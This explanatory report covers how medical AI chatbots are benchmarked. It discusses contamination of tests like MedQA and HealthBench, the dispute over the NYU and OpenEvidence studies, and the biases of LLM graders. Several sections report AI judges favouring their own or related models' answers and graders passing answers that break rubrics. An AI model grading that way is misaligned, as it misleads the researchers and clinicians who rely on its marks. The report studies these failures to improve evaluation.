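To reach 97.4%, it would need to have memorised 75% of the questions. GPT-5.2 would need 44% and Claude only 6%. All of these shares are possible, because MedQA's makers published it in 2021 and copies are easy to find online. The third test makes the extreme case less plausible, but it can't distinguish a true share of 5% from one of 50%.

The order of the general-purpose models also changed between tests. GPT-5.2 led Gemini by 8.7 points on HealthBench but was slightly behind it in the physicians' ratings, which were too close to separate the three models. GPT-5.2 having an advantage on OpenAI's own test could explain the change, but so could a different mix of questions.

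The team also left web search on for the general-purpose models. A model that had never seen a MedQA question in training could have found it online, with the answer, during the test. Checking only the training data for contamination would miss this.

After the second round of review, the team agreed to call the physicians' ratings its primary evidence and HealthBench supplementary.

### The companies' criticisms

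Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, said that the study compared a model that had "all the test answers and questions in the training data" with one whose makers had chosen to leave them out. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) also quotes Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, who argued that AI graders "tend to reward family resemblance".

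Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* reproduces parts of OpenEvidence's LinkedIn post. The company said it had entered common test questions into other models and found that they had already seen both the questions and the answers. It also gave an example in which its tool scored 20% worse on HealthBench for leaving out a particular email header. Kucharski notes that OpenEvidence had itself announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam in 2025. That makes it harder for the company to dismiss exam questions altogether, though it does not answer the objection that models may have seen them before.

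OpenEvidence went further and accused the researchers of a "massive undisclosed conflict of interest". *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's claim that they had asked for programming access to its tool to power an in-house medical AI and build a competing product, and that the study appeared after it refused. The company wrote to the journal asking for a retraction and a public apology. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests under the rules of the hospital and the journal, but declined to comment further. Outsiders cannot check the company's account of these private dealings, and even if true, it would not show whether the 12 physicians marked the answers fairly.

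UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce the sample. The team had published its marking scale and some example questions but not the full set. This is a drawback of keeping questions private, but publishing them would have let the next generation of models train on them.

Two outside researchers, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak that they found the physicians' test the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that general-purpose models are more fluent and conversational, which would help them with human markers as well.

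### The rival study

Three days after the NYU study came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to Palmer. By the end of June, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had data from 149 US physicians. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* reports that these physicians preferred OpenEvidence to all three general-purpose rivals.

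The physicians compared two answers to a question in their specialty, shown side by side without the systems' names, and said which was better on five qualities. The main set had 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June. Claude Opus 4.6 lightly reworded them to remove identifying details. The researchers also used 187 HealthBench questions as a check.

They scored each system by the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, counting ties as neither. These are the results for accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals for OpenEvidence:

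| | New questions | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenEvidence** | +24.7 (18.4 to 30.8) | +14.1 (3.3 to 25.3) |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | −1.5 | −9.1 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| **GPT-5.5** | −21.1 | −8.0 |

On the other four qualities, OpenEvidence's figures on the new questions ranged from +26.2 to +38.8.

OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed their statistical methods in advance, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. These precautions guard against bias in the analysis but not in the choice of questions or physicians. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, and those who did preferred its answers more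 strongly than the others did, though the tool also won clearly among physicians without accounts.

Physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and complete, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 ranked last, but OpenEvidence still won more comparisons than it lost when its answer was the shorter one.

The new questions came from users of OpenEvidence, which had built its product around such questions. The NYU team's questions came from people using GPT. Either set could suit one kind of system better even if no model had been trained on it. Feng and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors may use the two kinds of tool for different purposes.

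The results on HealthBench conflict more directly. In the NYU study, AI graders scored OpenEvidence 14 to 25 points below the general-purpose models on HealthBench questions. In the second study, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to HealthBench questions on all five qualities. If training on HealthBench had made the general-purpose models' answers much better, physicians should have noticed, so more of the NYU gap may have come from the rubrics and how the graders applied them. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because the second used different questions and a newer version of OpenEvidence.

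A third set of mostly unpublished questions, NOHARM, also favoured clinical tools. Palmer reports that in this safety test, based on real requests for specialists' advice, four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general-purpose models. New questions rule out the possibility that models did well because they had seen the test, but the choice of questions could still explain a result, so they do not settle which kind of system is better.

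Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. Like the physicians, the models generally ranked OpenEvidence first, which counts against the strongest form of Bonis's complaint. They ranked the others differently from the physicians.

The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau. Four systems make six pairs, so over five qualities there are 30 pairs to put in order. Assuming no ties, the average taus they report correspond to these counts:

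| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.467 | 22 | 8 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 0.267 | 19 | 11 |
| **All three combined** | −0.067 | 14 | 16 |
| **GPT-5.5** | −0.200 | 12 | 18 |

Tau counts every reversal equally, even between systems that the physicians could hardly tell apart, such as Claude and Gemini on accuracy, so it makes the judges look somewhat worse than they were. But GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much higher than the physicians did, and combining the three judges did not correct for this. The NYU team had used a similar panel to reduce bias in its HealthBench scores, though its graders had rubrics to follow, unlike these judges.

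### How researchers test for contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen test questions is to search its training data for them. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 by taking three random 50-character strings from each question, ignoring spaces and symbols, and counting the question as seen if any of them appeared in the training data. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), Singhal and colleagues at Google ran a similar search for their medical model Med-PaLM 2. They counted a question as seen if the whole question, or at least 512 characters in a row, appeared in the training data. They found 0.9% of MedQA's questions and 48% of those in a small medical genetics set. Med-PaLM 2 did slightly better on the overlapping questions in six of nine test sets, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

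This kind of search misses translations and paraphrases. It can also count a question as seen when the training data contained the question without its answer. For a closed model, readers also have to trust the owner's result.

Outsiders can instead give the model the first half of a question and ask it to continue. For example, a question might begin with a 58-year-old woman who has had swollen hands for three months. A model with general medical knowledge could predict that joint pain and a blood test come next, but not that she keeps two parrots and has a potassium level of 5.3. If the model supplies both of those details, the question was almost certainly in its training data.

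Nori, King and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) and found no sign that it had memorised their US licensing exam questions. They warned that the method could miss contamination. A model may have learned that a particular case goes with answer C without being able to reproduce the text of the case, and its owner may have trained it not to reproduce long passages. Outsiders without the training data can sometimes show that a model has seen a question, but they can't rule it out.

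OpenEvidence's demonstration on LinkedIn was an informal test of the same general kind, and its strength depends on what the models produced. A correct answer is weak evidence that a model had seen the question, because it could come from general medical knowledge. A model's claim to recognise a question may be false. A word-for-word continuation of the question would be much stronger evidence, provided that web search was off.

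Another approach is for researchers to reword a question, reorder its options or replace some of them, while keeping the medical content the same. A model that has memorised "C" will answer incorrectly when the right answer moves to A. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. The accuracy of six models fell by 9 to 38 percentage points.

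The changed questions are harder than the originals, so lower scores on them are weaker evidence of memorising than they seem. A doctor who recognises the right treatment when it is on the list may hesitate to reject every option. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give both versions to physicians, or to a model that cannot have seen the originals, and measure how far their scores fall. Even a drop that the added difficulty doesn't explain would show only that a model depends on familiar wording or patterns, which it might have learned from similar questions rather than from the test itself.

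Test makers can also put a marker in their files, a long random string that appears nowhere else, so that developers can find the files and remove them before training. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data included some document containing it, though this might have been a web page that quoted the marker and none of the questions. BIG-bench included such a marker, and parts of the test still got into GPT-4's training data. A marker also doesn't help developers find copies of a test that people have already made without it.

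Questions written after a model's training ended, such as those from the NYU clinicians and from OpenEvidence's users, avoid most of these difficulties. A lower score on new questions may mean only that they are harder, so it helps to compare how two systems' results change from old questions to new ones. In the study by Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence's advantage on accuracy was about ten points larger on the new questions than on HealthBench, which is consistent with the general-purpose models having trained on HealthBench. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the difference could also have arisen because the new questions came from OpenEvidence's own users.

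New questions also lose their value once they are public. Feng and colleagues released their questions, answers and ratings so that others could check the work, and later models can now train on all of it. The NYU team's questions will stay useful for longer if the companies whose models it tested do not train on what the team sent them.

### When the grader has seen the test

All of these methods test whether the examinee is contaminated, meaning that it has seen the questions it is answering, but a grader can be contaminated too. In Spichak's summary, the reviewers objected that general-purpose models had trained on the answers and would therefore judge other such models too favourably. The reviewers had made these points separately, and they are different problems. Training on the answers can raise a model's own score as an examinee, while a contaminated grader affects the score of every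 system it marks, including systems that have never seen the test.

A grader that has memorised a model answer may treat it as the only right one. Suppose a test asks how to treat a simple bladder infection in a healthy woman, and the published model answer recommends nitrofurantoin. A chatbot recommends fosfomycin, another standard choice. The rubric requires only that the response "recommends a suitable first-line antibiotic", so a physician would mark the criterion as met. A grader whose training data repeatedly paired this question with nitrofurantoin may be more likely to return "not met".

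The researchers might never suspect the cause, since they gave the grader no model answer. A chatbot trained on the same test would recommend nitrofurantoin and pass, so the grader's contamination would add to the advantage the chatbot already had from its own. A contaminated grader could also penalise a chatbot that follows newer guidelines than the model answer does.

How much this matters depends on the rubric. If a criterion names the drugs that count, the grader has little need to rely on memory. On MedQA, where the grader only matches a letter to the answer key, memory can do little harm. The risk is greatest with broad criteria and with graders that compare two answers without any rubric, as in the study by Feng and colleagues.

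Contamination can also make a grader look better than it is, because the physicians' verdicts that researchers use to validate HealthBench graders are public. If a grader has memorised 30% of those verdicts and agrees with physicians on 75% of the rest, its measured agreement will be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75, or 82.5%. When it marks a new chatbot's answers, it can't rely on memorised verdicts, so its agreement will be only 75%. A correction to the new chatbot's score based on the validation results would therefore be too small.

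The NYU team's change of graders may have increased this risk. The GPT-4.1 snapshot is a month older than HealthBench, so it can't have been trained on the published files, though OpenAI was already developing the test and outsiders don't know whether any of it reached the model earlier. The panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the influence of a single company, but all three models came out at least seven months after the test and could have been trained on it.

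Neither study measured how contamination affects a model's grading. In the NYU study, models graded the HealthBench answers and physicians marked the clinicians' questions, so no answers were graded by both. Feng and colleagues came closer, because they had physicians' judgments on both new and HealthBench questions and gave the models the same pairs. But they report one average correlation for each judge rather than separate figures for new and public questions.

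Separate agreement figures for published and new questions would help, although a judge might agree less with physicians on new questions because those are harder to judge. A better design would include a grader that predates the public test, such as GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 both agreed less with physicians on new answers than on HealthBench's published ones, the new answers would probably be harder to mark. If only GPT-5.2's agreement fell, contamination would be the more likely explanation.

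The main requirement would be physicians' time. Researchers would need about 900 physician verdicts on each set of answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one grader's agreement from 85% to 80%. They would need more to show that one grader's agreement had fallen further than the other's. HealthBench already supplies the verdicts for the public set. Once GPT-4.1 is no longer available, researchers could use an open-weight model from before May 2025, such as Qwen3-32B, as the older grader.

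## Medical models trained and graded by related models

Developers often use a strong general model to train a smaller medical one, and researchers may then grade the smaller model's answers with the same general model or a closely related one. The smaller model can score well partly because it learned the grader's preferences during training, even if neither model was trained on the test questions.

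### Learning from the grader's text

A developer gives a large model, the teacher, thousands of questions and trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's answers word by word. The student learns both facts and writing habits, such as opening with a summary or ending with a list of warning signs. If a grader from the teacher's family favors answers written that way, it will give the student higher marks than an equally capable grader from another family would.

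Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage* and measured it on general rather than medical questions. They had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the trained copies' answers in pairs.

The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared. If two equally good students each win 60% of the comparisons judged by their own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other, each student's average is 50%. Since 60% is a fifth higher than 50%, the score is 20%.

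With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The second result doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama graded fairly, because if both give higher marks to the same features, the effects cancel out in this comparison.

The score also depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

| Judge's relation to the teacher | Leakage score |
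|---|---|
| **Same model** | 23.6% |
| **Teacher had itself learned from the judge's text** | 19.3–22.3% |
| **Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo** | 8.9% |
| **Same company, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 2.8% |

The last figure may be low partly because the older judges were less consistent.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. A small classifier could, naming the right student 82.4% of the time when guessing would have succeeded a third of the time. When the team had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to account for about half of the effect. (The starting figure is lower here because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available and the team had to use Gemini 2.0 as the judge.)

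### Learning from the grader's marks

A grader can also shape a model through reinforcement learning, without writing any of its training text. For each question, the model gives several answers, and the grader marks each one against a rubric. These marks are the rewards. A program compares each mark with the average for that question, then adjusts the model's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

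Suppose a model writes four replies to the parent of the feverish baby, and the grader gives them 4, 3, 3 and 2 out of 5. The average is 3, so training encourages the first reply and discourages the last. A grader that gave every reply one point more would have the same effect, because the average would also rise by one point. But suppose the last reply deserves its 2 because it wrongly calls the fever harmless, and an inaccurate grader gives it 5. The average is then 3.75, and training encourages the dangerous reply most.

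Ye and colleagues tried the extreme case, in which a model grades its own answers during training. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations, with the physicians' rubrics, and tested it on HealthBench Hard. GPT-4.1 gave the trained model 0.500, up from 0.147 before training. A version trained with a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B as its grader got 0.446. Since a grader from another company also scored the model much higher after training, the model had not just learned to meet its own grading standards.

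The team found that adding some of GPT-4.1's verdicts to the training data helped the smaller Qwen3-8B. This is a sensible way to train a weak grader, but GPT-4.1 is then no longer an independent judge of the result.

### The re-marked HealthBench answers

In a study from October, *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such scores when the grader changes after training. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on the same medical questions and rubrics but with different graders supplying the reward. GPT-4o mini then marked the trained models' answers to 3,931 English HealthBench conversations.

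Because GPT-4o mini was also one of the training graders, the team had GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model from a different family, mark the same saved answers with the same prompt. Scores are out of 100:

| Grader used in training | Marked by GPT-4o mini | Marked by GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini (the team's method, RaRE)** | 36.35 | 35.45 | −0.90 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
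| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1** | 34.68 | 32.18 | −2.50 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| **GPT-4o** | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |

Every score fell, so GLM is the stricter grader. The four models trained without an OpenAI grader lost 1.6 points on average. The model trained with GPT-4o lost 5.1 points and went from 2.6 points ahead of the model trained with Qwen3-235B to half a point behind it.

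Half a point is too little to show that the GPT-4o-trained model is worse, because the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4o mini's marks extend about a point either way. The team gives no intervals for GLM's marks. The loss of a 2.6-point lead is harder to attribute to chance. The ranking stayed mostly the same, with three of the 21 possible pairs changing places.

The OpenAI graders may have given higher marks to a style they had rewarded in training. The graders used in training and testing may also overlook the same faults, so a model can learn a fault in training and lose no marks for it in the test. Liu and colleagues found signs of such leniency when they paired GPT-4o mini with a newer DeepSeek model in further training runs. The two graders disagreed sharply on about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o mini gave the higher mark in 99.6% of those cases. In one case, the rubric required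 the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer said overriding it could be justified, yet GPT-4o mini gave it 4.99 out of 5, while the DeepSeek model gave it 1.96.

Length is a less likely explanation. The DeepSeek-trained model wrote very long answers too, and it lost the fewest points.

GLM may have its own preferences, perhaps ones it shares with DeepSeek, and no clinicians marked these answers. The team also didn't have GLM mark the untrained model, which scored 25.7 when GPT-4o mini marked it, so readers can't tell how much of each model's improvement remained when the grader changed.

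RaRE ranked first under both graders. It combines two graders' marks into a reward, giving more weight to the mark with less uncertainty. For example, if one grader puts all its probability on a 4 and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, the second grader's average mark is 3. That mark gets half the weight of the first, so the reward is 3.67 instead of the 3.5 that equal weights would give. RaRE excludes an answer from training when the two marks differ by more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale.

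A model trained on the plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's marks scored 30.7, between the scores of the models trained with each grader alone. Adding the rule about disagreements raised the score to 34.7.

RaRE's lead is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest, because they don't cover how much the score could vary if the team trained the same model again. In a smaller test with the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, raising the disagreement limit from 1.2 points to 1.4 cut the score from 33.0 to 27.3. Such a large drop from a small adjustment suggests that chance in training may affect the score a good deal.

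### Preference for a model's own answers

Models also favour their own answers when they have had no part in training the other systems. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer the 620 clinical questions that Feng and colleagues had released. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, without seeing who had written them. The average places below follow from the win rates and differences in the paper:

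| Model | Place it gave its own answers | Place the other seven gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| **Qwen 3.5 122B** | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

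The average difference was 1.22 places. The two OpenAI models had the largest differences, which matters because OpenAI's models are the most common graders in medicine. Claude Opus 5's difference could hardly have been larger, because the other models already placed its answers second on average.

Comparing how different judges rank the same answer is a fairer test of self-preference than counting how often a model ranks its own answer above others. Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges largely ranked them best too. The weaker Qwen model ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of its rivals' answers, but this was still higher than the other judges ranked them.

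Scores can also mislead. On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them more than two places higher. It must therefore have scored its rivals' answers lower by an even wider margin.

Hiding who wrote each answer offers little protection. When Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the names visible, the average difference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. In simulated consultations, where the models questioned a patient played by another model, the average difference was between 0.53 and 0.62.

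These results seem to conflict with the HealthBench comparison by Flathers and colleagues, who found almost no advantage for OpenAI's models when GPT-4.1 was the grader. The rubrics may explain the difference. In HealthBench, the grader checks whether a reply contains a particular piece of advice, while Ansari's team had graders score five broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and then give an overall ranking. Removing those five qualities changed little, and the team concludes that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. They did not test detailed medical rubrics, but they cite Pombal and colleagues, who found that self-preference persisted with yes-or-no criteria.

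A model may prefer its own answer for its medical content rather than its style. If it considers one drug the best treatment, it will recommend that drug and give high rankings to answers that do the same. When the model is right and the other seven are wrong, it is correct to rank its own answer highly. Ansari's team had not finished its physician review, so the study can't show how often self-preference was justified in this way.

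### Separating preference from quality

To tell whether a grader's preference is unfair, researchers need clinicians to mark the same answers without knowing who wrote them. In *CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gave itself 0.882, while its peers gave it 0.786 on average. The gap could come from self-preference or from HuatuoGPT marking every model generously, so comparing these scores isn't enough to show unfairness.

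In a hypothetical example, clinicians and a grader each check 1,000 criteria for two chatbots. Only one of the chatbots learned from models in the grader's family.

| | Related chatbot | Unrelated chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Criteria met, according to clinicians** | 600 | 520 |
| **Of these, passed by the grader** | 570 (95%) | 494 (95%) |
| **Criteria not met, according to clinicians** | 400 | 480 |
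| **Of these, passed by the grader** | 120 (30%) | 96 (20%) |
| **Grader's score** | 69% | 59% |

The grader's bias adds 4 points to the related chatbot's lead. The grader puts that chatbot 10 points ahead, but if it had passed only 20% of the chatbot's failures, as it did for the rival, the chatbot would have scored 65% and led by 6 points. The clinicians put the lead at 8 points, so comparing their result with the grader's shows only 2 points of bias. The rest is hidden because the grader's ordinary errors shrink the real lead from 8 points to 6. Researchers should therefore compare the grader's error rates on the two chatbots as well as the scores.

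An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% would require about 290 unmet criteria from each chatbot, or more if verdicts on the same answer are correlated.

Li, Sun and colleagues made a similar calculation for pairs of general answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 judged each pair, in which one answer came from a "student", a model that had learned from GPT-4's family. The team measured how often GPT-4 chose the student's answer when people had preferred the other one, then subtracted how often it chose the other answer when people had preferred the student's. The difference was 17.8 percentage points in the students' favour. Changing the prompt to counter the bias did not reduce it (18.3 points), but adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3.

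### Undisclosed relationships

This comparison works only if researchers know which chatbot is related to the grader, and they often don't, because the training data is undisclosed. Li, Sun and colleagues used the raw versions of Mistral and Qwen as students because the finished versions might already have learned from other companies' models. When they mixed a teacher's text with other material, leakage grew with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

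Readers therefore can't reliably tell from company names whether two models are related. Liu and colleagues say which grader supplied the reward for each of their models, but readers can't know everything Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on before that. GLM-5.3-Flash counts as unrelated because a different company makes it, though it too may have been trained on text from GPT or DeepSeek models.

An unusually high score from one grader suggests bias but does not prove it. Before its extra training, Qwen3-32B gave itself a higher HealthBench Hard score than GPT-4.1 gave it. This looks like self-preference, but Kimi K2's score for Qwen3-32B was also higher than GPT-4.1's, by nearly three-quarters as much. Weaker graders' mistakes may explain this, as Ye and colleagues argue. But unless Alibaba and Moonshot disclose what they trained Qwen and Kimi on, outsiders cannot rule out that the two models share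 training data.

### MedHELM's three-model jury

Many researchers try to reduce the influence of any one model family by using a panel of graders. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B as a jury for the 13 tests with free-text answers. Each juror rates an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score is the average of the nine ratings.

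To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers, with at least two clinicians for each. The table shows intraclass correlations, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Jury and clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **All 56 answers** | 0.474 (0.100–0.690) | 0.426 (0.295–0.585) |
| **31 clinical notes** | 0.305 (0–0.670) | 0.458 (0.201–0.945) |
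| **25 replies to patients' questions** | 0.625 (0.150–0.830) | 0.520 (0.500–0.534) |

The team says the jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other, but the intervals are far too wide to support that. On clinical notes, the jury did worse than both the clinicians and the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L, which reached 0.445.

The comparison also favors the jury. The jury's marks are compared with the clinicians' average, which is steadier than one person's marks, while the clinicians' figure comes from comparing individual clinicians with each other. And the team rescaled each rater's marks to remove differences in strictness, so a jury that gave every answer one point too many would get the same correlation.

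All three jurors were also among the nine models tested. Six of the nine had a juror from their own company, while DeepSeek R1 and the two Gemini models had none. If one juror adds half a point to answers from its own company's models, the average rises by 0.17, so a panel reduces the bias but does not remove it. But family preference did not decide the top places, since DeepSeek R1 tied for first overall and had the best score in patient communication, where the jury marks most of the tests. Dropping a juror whenever a related model is tested would create another problem, because some models would face stricter panels than others.

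*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature Medicine, adds a check on the choice of jurors. The team tested "all seven possible three-judge combinations" and found that the combinations agreed on the best and worst models in 12 of the 13 tests. No number of models can form exactly seven groups of three, but three jurors can form seven groups if single jurors and pairs count. The check may therefore have only regrouped the same three jurors, without trying any other model as a juror.

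A panel of graders helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three graders misses a dangerous error in 20% of the answers that contain one. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses 10.4%. If half of each grader's misses fall on answers that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent, the vote misses 13.1%. If they all miss the same answers, the vote misses 20%, as a single grader would.

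Medical graders can easily share mistakes, since they may have learned from the same outdated guideline or from each other's text. In their May review, Li and colleagues present panels as a way to reduce self-preference, but also warn that graders can fail in the same ways as the models they mark. In *CLExEval*, GPT-4o mini passed a smaller share of bad answers than any other judge, but it still passed nearly half of those that people agreed were failures. If all of a panel's members are that lenient, a majority vote won't fix the problem.

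Liu and colleagues acknowledge that combining graders doesn't remove biases the graders share. They also point out that ignoring disagreements could discard cases in which one grader correctly spots a danger the other misses. Clinicians who check a panel's work therefore need to review both the disputed answers and a random sample of those the panel passed unanimously. If 1% of the unanimous passes contain a serious error, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

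## Test items and patient records sent to the grader's owner

Another drawback of using a panel of closed graders from three companies is that researchers have to send their test to all three. When a test is marked against a rubric, each grading call includes the question, the reply and a criterion, so the grader's owner has received the whole rubric by the end of grading. The owner of the chatbot being tested receives only the question.

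When the chatbot being tested runs on the researchers' own computers, it is easy to overlook that grading can still send the test items to an outside company. Suppose a hospital writes 300 secret questions with 10 criteria each and tries them on an open-weight model in its own server room. Nothing leaves the building until the hospital uses GPT-4.1 to mark the answers, which takes 3,000 calls to OpenAI. If OpenAI later trained a model on the text of those calls, that model could do well on the test without being any better at medicine.

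The company that owns the grader has to receive text on its computers in order to grade it. The company may then delete the text at once or store it for days or years. It trains on the text only if it later uses a stored copy to adjust a model's weights.

A private test loses its value mainly if a company trains on it. Sending patient records to a company may break the law or the agreement under which the researchers obtained them, even if the company never trains on them.

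### The 2024 count of exposed tests

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* how much test material researchers gave OpenAI during ChatGPT's first year. They searched for papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023 that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, in fields such as healthcare and psychology as well as computer science. Of the 255 papers they found, 212 contained a proper evaluation.

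OpenAI said it might train on conversations from the ChatGPT website but not on text sent through its API, so the team counted a leak only when a paper's researchers had used the website. This was true of 90 papers (42%), which exposed 4,714,753 items from 263 datasets. More than half of the datasets had leaked almost completely.

The number of papers is more reliable than the number of items, because the team assumed that researchers had entered the whole dataset unless their paper mentioned taking a sample. Entering a whole dataset through the chat website was feasible because unofficial programs could submit questions automatically, and many of the papers mentioned using them. When several papers had used the same dataset, the team counted only the largest leak.

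These figures measure the data OpenAI could have trained on, and it may have trained on much less. Balloccu and colleagues did not test whether the exposure raised any model's scores. They cite a study by Aiyappa and colleagues in which ChatGPT, after updates, improved on tests it had already received, but a general improvement in the model could also explain that.

In their worst case, researchers also gave ChatGPT the correct answers, either as worked examples or because it was grading other systems against a reference. Medical researchers now routinely do the same when they have a model grade answers using a reference answer or a detailed rubric. Some of the exposed tests were unpublished exams in subjects such as medicine, so OpenAI may have been the only organisation to have them besides the people who wrote them.

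OpenAI's policy on API data dates from 1 March 2023, the day the company opened ChatGPT's models to programmers. Before then, it could also train on text sent through the API, so the review misses earlier tests of GPT-3. Research use of the website fell quickly after March, but some teams kept using it because it was free.

Researchers now usually run graders through an API, because pasting thousands of answers into a chat window is impractical. If a researcher pastes a few into ChatGPT without opting out, OpenAI may still use them as training data.

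### Discounts for sharing data

API customers can also choose to let a company train on their text, and OpenAI gives some of them free tokens for doing so. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible customers can get up to 1 million free tokens a day on its larger models, including snapshots of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and up to 10 million on smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini. If each of the hospital's 3,000 grading calls used 1,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 could mark the whole test in about three days at no charge. In return, OpenAI could use the questions, answers and rubric to train and evaluate future models.

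Only the owner of an organisation's OpenAI account can turn sharing on, so a researcher using a university's account may not know whether it is on. The researcher should ask before uploading a private test.

Google has a similar offer. According to its *Data logging and sharing*, customers who join the Contributor Tier pay up to 50% less for certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the graders in the NYU study. Google may then train on their text, and human reviewers may read it. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) already allowed the company to improve its products with text from the free service, but not with text from paying customers.

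### How long the companies keep text

Companies also store text that they don't train on, often to look for misuse. The table gives the terms for ordinary API customers in November 2026, taken from OpenAI's and Google's documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

| | Training on customers' text | Usual storage | Longer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days | Batch jobs, until the customer deletes them |
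| **Anthropic** | Only with the customer's permission | Up to 30 days | Flagged text, up to 2 years |
| **Google (paid Gemini API)** | Only if the customer shares it | Up to 55 days, in logs the customer can turn off | Saved datasets, with no fixed limit |

The 30-day figure for Anthropic comes from its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, but in *API and data retention* the company writes that it doesn't keep prompts and replies by default, except for certain models. A hospital would have to check its contract to find out which statement applies.

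Customers can ask OpenAI or Anthropic for zero data retention, under which the company normally stores neither the prompt nor the reply after answering. Large grading jobs often run as batches, which the company processes when it has spare capacity, but zero retention does not cover batches at either company. Anthropic keeps batch data for 29 days and does not stop a zero-retention customer from submitting a batch, so a team could put thousands of patient notes into storage by submitting them that way.

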